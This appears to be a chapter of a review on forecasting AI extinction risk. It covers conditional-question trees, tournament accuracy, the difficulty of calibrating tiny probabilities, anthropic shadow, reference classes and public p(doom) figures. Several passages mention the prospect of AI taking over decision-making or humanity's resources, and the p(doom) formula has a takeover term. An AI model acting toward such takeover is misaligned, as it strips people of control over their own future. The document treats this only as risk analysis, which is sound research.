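From May 2022 to October 2023, the institute ran a separate project on how to find questions whose answers would change people's views of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. Assuming that event happened, they could name another, and so on. The branches form a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network.

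The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will deprive large numbers of people in some country of their ordinary rights. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely many of these events were and how each answer would change their estimate of the chance of extinction. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. A question scores well if its answer could change the forecaster's estimate a lot and both answers are reasonably likely.

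The Brier score offers a simple way to see how such a calculation works. Let U be extinction from AI and E be the event in the question. The value of learning whether E happens is the average squared change in the forecaster's estimate:

value = P(E) × (P(U given E) − P(U))² + P(not E) × (P(U given not E) − P(U))²

Suppose someone puts extinction at 2%, gives the loss of rights a 10% chance, and would raise the estimate to 8% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the estimate falls to (2% − 0.1 × 8%) ÷ 0.9, or about 1.3%. The value is then

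0.1 × 0.06² + 0.9 × 0.0067² = 0.0004

Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would be worth 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, so this question provides about 2% of the maximum value. A question about an event that has a 0.1% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 20% provides less than 0.2% of the maximum.

The percentage depends on the scoring rule. The same answers give about 7% instead of 2% under the logarithmic score, so such figures are useful for ranking questions but mean little by themselves.

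McCaslin and colleagues also express each question's value as a percentage of the maximum. The question about lost rights averaged 3.55%. The best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectively, averaged 6.34%. The team compared these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting websites. The best of those, about success in aligning superintelligence, reached 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as the ones from the websites.

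These averages come from only eight forecasters and could easily change in a larger study. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical about AI and the experts highly concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from the effect of already being worried. The experts learned most from questions about whether researchers had aligned AI and about actual harm, while the superforecasters cared less about alignment and more about harm.

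A question can also be informative without helping people decide what to do. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more deaths in a world where the government makes masks compulsory, because governments do that when a pandemic is bad. The forecaster may still believe that masks save lives. Similarly, people might expect more risk from AI in a world where governments have passed strict emergency laws against it, without believing that the laws cause the risk.

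### Scoring the first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks. MATH contains competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth is when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

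| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. They weren't, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all. The combined strength of the evidence is therefore somewhere between 3.7 and 65, probably nearer 3.7.

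The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their smaller errors on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

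Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but a typical participant did no better than predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

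The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their long-run estimates were all close to zero. The institute had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-run estimates deserved more trust, but the most accurate forecasters did not give clearly higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the rest, so the results gave no reason to move towards a higher or lower estimate.

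In this tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate on AI. Readers therefore have less reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% just because superforecasters gave it. This doesn't show that 3% is the better estimate, since the four AI results concern what machines can do, not whether people can control them.

The superforecasters' conditional answers suggest that if faster-than-expected AI progress convinced them that AGI would certainly arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise from 0.225% to about 1%. That is still below the 2% that experts in the same survey gave without assuming AGI. Faster progress is a good reason for the superforecasters to raise their estimates, perhaps several times over, but to reach the experts' figures they would also have to change their minds about how dangerous AGI is.

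### The expert panel and the questions for 2030

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks experts and superforecasters about AI so it can record how their views change as AI advances. The panel includes specialists who wouldn't normally take part in a tournament, which should reduce one of the selection problems from 2022.

The panel's participants, like those in the tournament, have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. They have not underestimated the results of some other measures, including studies of how much AI helps people with practical tasks. Few of the experts surveyed expect changes as drastic as leaders of AI companies predict. The institute is trying to identify the panel's best forecasters of AI, whose estimates could eventually carry more weight than the group median.

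Superforecasters and specialists have so far agreed more in the institute's separate work on specific dangers, giving fairly similar answers about how AI could contribute to biological attacks and which safeguards would help. These questions concern existing hazards and people who would misuse AI, whereas the tournament's largest disagreements were about AI that nobody had yet built.

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. If AI has not caused human extinction by then, readers will learn almost nothing about the extinction forecasts, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.9999% chance and the experts gave it 99.98%. The question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists is more useful, because the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the result nine times the probability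 that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the result only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, which is very little evidence that they were right to expect slower progress.

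## The dispute over whether the estimates can be calibrated, 2018–2026

Nobody will be able to score the tournament's forecasts of extinction, even after its 2030 questions resolve. Researchers were arguing about this before the tournament began. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox presented early work on their review of forecasting methods at a Cambridge conference in 2018 and published the review in 2020.

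Beard and colleagues collected 66 sources that gave a probability for some catastrophe, and rated ten methods for estimating such probabilities on four criteria. Rigour refers to how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty refers to how well it shows what the forecaster doesn't know and counteracts bias. Accessibility refers to whether a small research group could apply it properly. Utility refers to whether the results help people choose policies and seem credible to those who must act on them.

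| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Large scientific models, adapted | High | High | Very low | High |
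| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by skill | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every AI source in the review relied at least partly on opinion, even the 2017 fault tree that compared Bostrom's views with Goertzel's. A fault tree is rated higher than one person's opinion, but it loses much of that advantage when one small group guesses all the inputs.

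For AI, the review recommended replacing simple surveys with structured elicitation. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. A good interviewer can also help before anyone gives a number. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to reject the idea. He challenged them to name a fundamental reason it couldn't happen and asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still called it impossible, and the experts agreed reasonably well. The 2022 tournament, a much larger attempt at structured discussion that also covered AI, produced no such agreement.

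In his 2020 reply to the review, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of GCRI points out that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results. The ratings in the table fit this pattern. If "very low" counts as 1 and "high" as 4, the average rating for rigour, uncertainty and utility is 1.6 for methods with high accessibility, 2.4 for those with medium accessibility and 2.9 for those with low accessibility. Adapting a large scientific model, the hardest method, scores 4.0. But the ratings are informal judgements, so the pattern may partly reflect the raters' respect for difficult methods.

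Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*. They accepted this trade-off but said researchers could easily do better on both rigour and accessibility. For example, their earlier review had pointed out that writing down one's assumptions and degree of uncertainty takes little time, yet many authors don't do it, partly because they fear looking less credible.

Baum also questioned how often anyone needs the number. An action that lowers a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He thought decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the estimate itself.

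### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Under an ordinary scoring rule, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. This is no longer true if one of the outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecast. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance but cares only about their score should forecast 0%, because that forecast is perfect in every future in which anyone checks it.

The economists Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that the average Metaculus forecast in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. They also repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because Metaculus can only ask its users to answer in good faith.

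Robin Hanson suggested a market in something that would still be valuable during a catastrophe, such as places in survival shelters. Traders would pay more for a place if they thought disaster was likely. Such a market suits asteroids or nuclear war better than a superintelligence, which might be able to reach people in shelters.

A more practical approach is to score people on related questions that will have answers, such as whether a terrorist group will detonate a nuclear weapon. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to establish how skill at short-term questions relates to skill at long-term ones. Forecasters' early accuracy in the tournament later turned out to have almost no correlation with their estimates for 2100, so giving the accurate ones more weight would probably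 have changed the result little.

### How many cases a small probability needs

Suppose a forecaster gives each of n independent events a 5% chance, and none of them happens. If the forecaster was right, the chance of this outcome was 0.95ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a claim if the data would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring had the claim been true. The chance is 5.1% for 58 events and 4.8% for 59, so it takes 59 such forecasts to reject the forecaster's 5%.

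| Stated probability | Questions without an event needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of questions needed to test a forecast is roughly 3 divided by the forecast probability. Even 59 questions make a weak test. If a forecaster gives each event a 5% chance and the true chance is 1%, there is still a 45% chance that at least one event happens and the test fails to reject the forecast.

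Figures that are too low are much easier to refute. If someone gives each of the 59 events a 0.01% chance and one happens, that result had only about a 0.6% chance if the forecaster was right. A forecaster who fears being visibly wrong therefore has a reason to avoid very low numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records can't show who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except when it is below 1%, which they report as 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of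 the better average score.

The problem is easier than those numbers suggest. In the experiment, the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill, and only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. An examiner could instead check only the events that the cautious forecaster called 1% likely. About 0.5% of them would happen, and roughly 3,000 would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration. If the true probabilities were closer to one in a million, 299 would be enough, so a forecasting organisation could find out who exaggerates by writing a few hundred questions about rare events.

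Testing forecasters on questions about other subjects would still require assuming that skill at those questions carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record is no reason to believe the prediction. Writing 59 questions about AI instead doesn't solve the problem either, because the answers would depend on many of the same developments and so wouldn't be independent.

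### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low for any catastrophe that would leave no observers, because people can only study the history of a planet on which somebody survived. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the part of history that nobody could be alive to observe.

In a thought experiment, 1,000 planets with life are in a dangerous universe, where each has a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and 1,000 are in a safer one, where the chance is 10%. In both universes, a catastrophe has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet.

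| | Dangerous universe | Safer universe |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe without survivors | 450 | 90 |

In the dangerous universe, 550 planets still have people on them, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have had a catastrophe. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would greatly underestimate it, since it is actually 50%. A history without catastrophe is also weak evidence about which universe you live in, because 91% of inhabited planets in the dangerous universe have such a history, compared with 99% in the safer one.

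Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates of risk. The online post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also opposes correcting for it, though its author is extremely uncertain. The table shows how the correction can cancel out. More planets still have people in the safer universe (910 compared with 550), so being alive is evidence that you live there. Combining that evidence with the clean record gives odds of 900 to 500 in favour of the safer universe. You would get the same odds by counting every planet without a catastrophe and ignoring the shadow.

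Treating your own existence as evidence resembles the self-indication assumption, which philosophers also dispute when they discuss the doomsday argument. Forecasters can partly avoid the question by studying near misses, because survivors can observe them.

The anthropic shadow affects estimates of AI risk less than estimates of asteroid or pandemic risk, because nobody estimates AI risk by counting past extinctions caused by AI. It can still affect AI estimates indirectly if a forecaster starts from the frequency of natural catastrophes.

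### Choosing a reference class

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI and calculated how often each led to extinction. The rates for three of these classes over the first fifty years show how much the estimate depends on which class is used.

| Reference class | Rate | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species far more capable than others | Share of other species driven to extinction | 6.69% | 0–67% |
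| Threats that people have said could end humanity, such as asteroids or biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0–0.056% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% | 0.61–6.33% |

The first average is more than 1,200 times the second. AI belongs at least loosely to both classes, so neither comparison is simply a mistake. Arguments about superintelligence often compare it to humans, and many large animals went extinct after humans arrived. But the case that AI could cause human extinction also rests mostly on argument, and most other things people have feared would end humanity have tiny estimated probabilities.

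The rate for inventions comes from cases in which nothing happened. Freitas-Groff started from a standard prior that treats the record as if it already contained half an extinction and half a non-extinction. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Twelve harmless inventions would give 3.8%. Laplace's rule, which Davidson used as his starting point for AI timelines, would give 1 ÷ 14, or 7.1%, from the same twelve. With no extinction on record, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. It also depends on who decides which inventions looked threatening, and Freitas-Groff admits that this judgment was subjective.

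Even within one class, the estimate depends on the type of average. The weighted geometric mean for new species is 0.524%, about a thirteenth of the ordinary mean. As with Bates's simulation, a forecaster who wants a single probability for a decision should normally use the ordinary mean.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Splitting the weight equally between new species and known threats gives 3.3%, and putting a tenth on new species gives 0.7%. Almost all of each estimate comes from the weight on the species comparison, so people who disagree about the estimate should argue about that weight.

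Freitas-Groff considered the classes together and arrived at a prior between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070. The prior that AGI would control the resources humans now have was higher, at 5% to 60%. Most of the comparisons do not support a chance of extinction above 50%, but they give some reason for concern that does not depend on a detailed story about AI.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

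Forecasts of AI catastrophe could change how companies and governments behave, and therefore change the risk. If forecasters gave 100 warnings of a 20% chance of disaster, and people halved the risk each time, about 10 disasters would happen instead of 20. The forecasters would look badly calibrated even though 20% was the correct estimate if nobody acted on the warnings.

A forecaster can try to allow for the reaction. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody pays attention, and every percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that remove half a point. Publishing 20% would lower the risk to 10%. The only forecast that comes true is the x for which

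x = 20% − x/2

which is 13.3%. In practice nobody knows how strongly people would react, and the figure hides the more useful information that doing nothing would mean a 20% risk.

Climate researchers deal with this by publishing separate projections for different emissions paths. The same could work for AI, with one estimate for a world that adopts certain safety rules and another for a world that doesn't. People could only ever test the estimate for the path they take, but a government choosing between the paths needs both.

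A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought that AI has no clear "do nothing" case. Forecasters can leave people out of the calculation for asteroids, and for climate change they can assume that nobody cuts emissions on purpose. But the companies that build AI also try to make it reliable, because customers want products that do what they ask, so a forecaster has to decide how much of that ordinary work counts as an effort to reduce the risk. Forecasters can still compare two specific policies without agreeing on what "no safety work" would mean, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities were useless for AI.

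### Who becomes a forecaster

Many of the people who estimate AI risk chose to work on it because they were worried, which can raise their average estimate even if each of them reasons well. If 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 1%, their average is 5.9%. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second then go into AI safety without changing their estimates, the average among safety researchers is 18.5%.

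Narayanan and Kapoor think such selection inflates estimates in several groups. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine a change for the worse. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause within AI safety.

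Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who see AI as an ordinary tool have fewer reservations about building it for a living. In Field's survey, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 and industry respondents 3.6. The safety researchers knew more about safety concepts but somewhat less about technical machine learning, so each group could say the other lacked relevant knowledge. Both groups were small, and only about eighteen respondents came from industry.

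AI Impacts has tried to invite people regardless of their interest in the risk, but this doesn't remove this kind of selection, because people still choose their own professions.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using these probabilities in policy, drawing on several of the difficulties above. They emphasise that even careful forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They saw no special knowledge that made these guesses better than anyone else's.

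They expect another problem in future tournaments. If organisers reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, forecasters might start from the first tournament's medians and agree more closely without having learned anything new about AI.

They also argue that, because scoring rules penalize low forecasts severely, a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should rationally report a number from its upper end. They explain more accurately in a footnote that the forecaster does best by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should report about 5%, which looks high in that range on a logarithmic scale but isn't an exaggeration.

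Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons the estimates might be too high. They consider this fair because the people who want to restrict AI cite the estimates, and so must justify them. That burden of proof is reasonable when deciding whether a government may limit people's freedom, but reasons the estimates might be too low matter just as much to someone who simply wants the best estimate.

They advise governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the danger from AI turned out to be negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also work well if the risk is high.

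Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, makes a similar objection in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that saying restrictions would increase the risk is itself a forecast, and asks how large the increase would be. Words such as "negligible" also express a probability, but readers interpret them differently.

A simple calculation shows how a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if

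0.1 × p × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means that p is more than 0.1%. A government that accepts the other figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if p were below 0.1%. It might instead reject the rule because it doubts that the rule would work, so outsiders can't always read a probability from a decision. But the government can't avoid making some judgement about the risk by refusing to write a number down.

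Hickman also thinks that changes in a forecast can be informative even when people disagree about its level. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Over the same period, newspapers and politicians made conflicting statements that were hard to combine. The episode is good evidence that forecasts can track a developing crisis, but the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border, and it isn't clear what comparable evidence they would have for AI.

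Her example of two people who disagree about AI also shows, unintentionally, that putting numbers on beliefs can reveal contradictions between them. A sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic gives a 1% chance. These figures contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have noticed the mistake if the sceptic had only said "negligible", "more worrying" and "unlikely".

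Some decisions do not require an accurate estimate of the total risk. People can compare safety programmes by the proportion of the risk each would remove, as with the interventions in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. They still need estimates of how well the programmes work, but researchers may be able to test those on current AI systems.

In a related argument, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much a government that cares about everyone's welfare would pay to reduce the risk. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. The result holds for many parameter values in their model, though part of it depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. If welfare can rise without limit as people become richer, a government might accept some risk of extinction in return for very fast growth, but it would still pay a lot to reduce that risk.

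Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this kind of reasoning because multiplying an unfounded probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. For example, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to call for measures as drastic as stopping AI development. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe in him. The comparison is weak for a probability as high as 1%, but their objection that nobody has established the 1% figure still applies.

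### Ranges instead of single figures

The betting definition of probability assumes that you have one price at which you would either buy or sell a bet. With very little evidence, you might have two. For a bet that pays £1 if AI causes a catastrophe, you might pay at most 1 penny but sell only for 20 pence or more, and not trade at prices in between. Your probability is then imprecise, and runs from 1% to 20%.

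Beard and colleagues describe a method in which a forecaster states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction. Evidence that humans adapt well to changes in their environment might support survival for the next 1,000 years to a degree of 30% and extinction to a degree of 10%. The remaining 60% supports neither, because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. This can be read as a probability of extinction between 10% and 70%. Other people can then see how much of the answer comes from evidence and how much is ignorance.

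A range of 1% to 20% is a more honest description of what most people know about AI risk than a single 5%, but it doesn't always lead to a decision. It supports the $10 billion safety rule, which is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. If another rule were worthwhile only above 5%, the range wouldn't determine whether to adopt it, and the government would need another principle, such as preparing for the upper end of the range. That principle could also justify unlimited spending on any danger with a wide enough range.

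Ranges can also widen quickly when forecasters combine them. If an argument has six premises and each has a probability between 30% and 70%, the lowest product is 0.07% and the highest is 11.8%. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges in this way exaggerates the uncertainty, because the six values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The exaggeration is smaller if the premises depend on a shared cause. Forecasters still have to choose the ends of each range by judgement, so a range can be as overconfident as a single number.

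The review also recommends reporting likelihood and confidence separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Likelihood is the probability of the outcome, and confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An estimate of AI risk could then read "about 5%, with low confidence". A minister would know that the number might change a great deal, but could still use it if the decision couldn't wait.

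### p(doom) in public

Most of the figures that reach the public have neither a range nor a level of confidence. In their 2026 paper, Growiec and Prettner reproduce some of these figures from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Person | Public estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety | More than 80% |
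| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% |

The table gives no dates, outcomes or conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the spread is real disagreement. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, not about how likely anyone is to build it. Growiec and Prettner also remark that heads of AI companies give rather high figures and continue to develop AI at full speed.

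The definition of p(doom) can shift within a single paper. Growiec and Prettner first say that it usually means human extinction this century, and later use it for extinction or permanent disempowerment. They also describe Toby Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6 as a probability of extinction, although Ord was estimating existential catastrophe.

They provide a formula that at least shows what a figure is made of. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over decision-making, p₃ the chance that its goals are bad from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and can't correct itself. Then

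p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the answer is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive, takeover has a 30% chance, and the other two values are 30% and 50%, the answer is 20%. Very different expectations can again produce almost the same figure. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations to match public estimates, and they ask readers not to attribute the inputs to anyone on the list.

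Growiec and Prettner decline to give their own p(doom) because the uncertainty is so great, and instead ask how much risk a society should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Others have warned of the danger without giving a number. In May 2023 many leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". People with estimates as far apart as 2% and 60% could sign it. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they praise its bluntness and would prefer such a claim to a number that looks more scientific than it is.

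Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of what can happen when officials use such estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They recommend no estimate of their own, but they write that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic. That implies a limit of roughly 0.015%, about a twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100.
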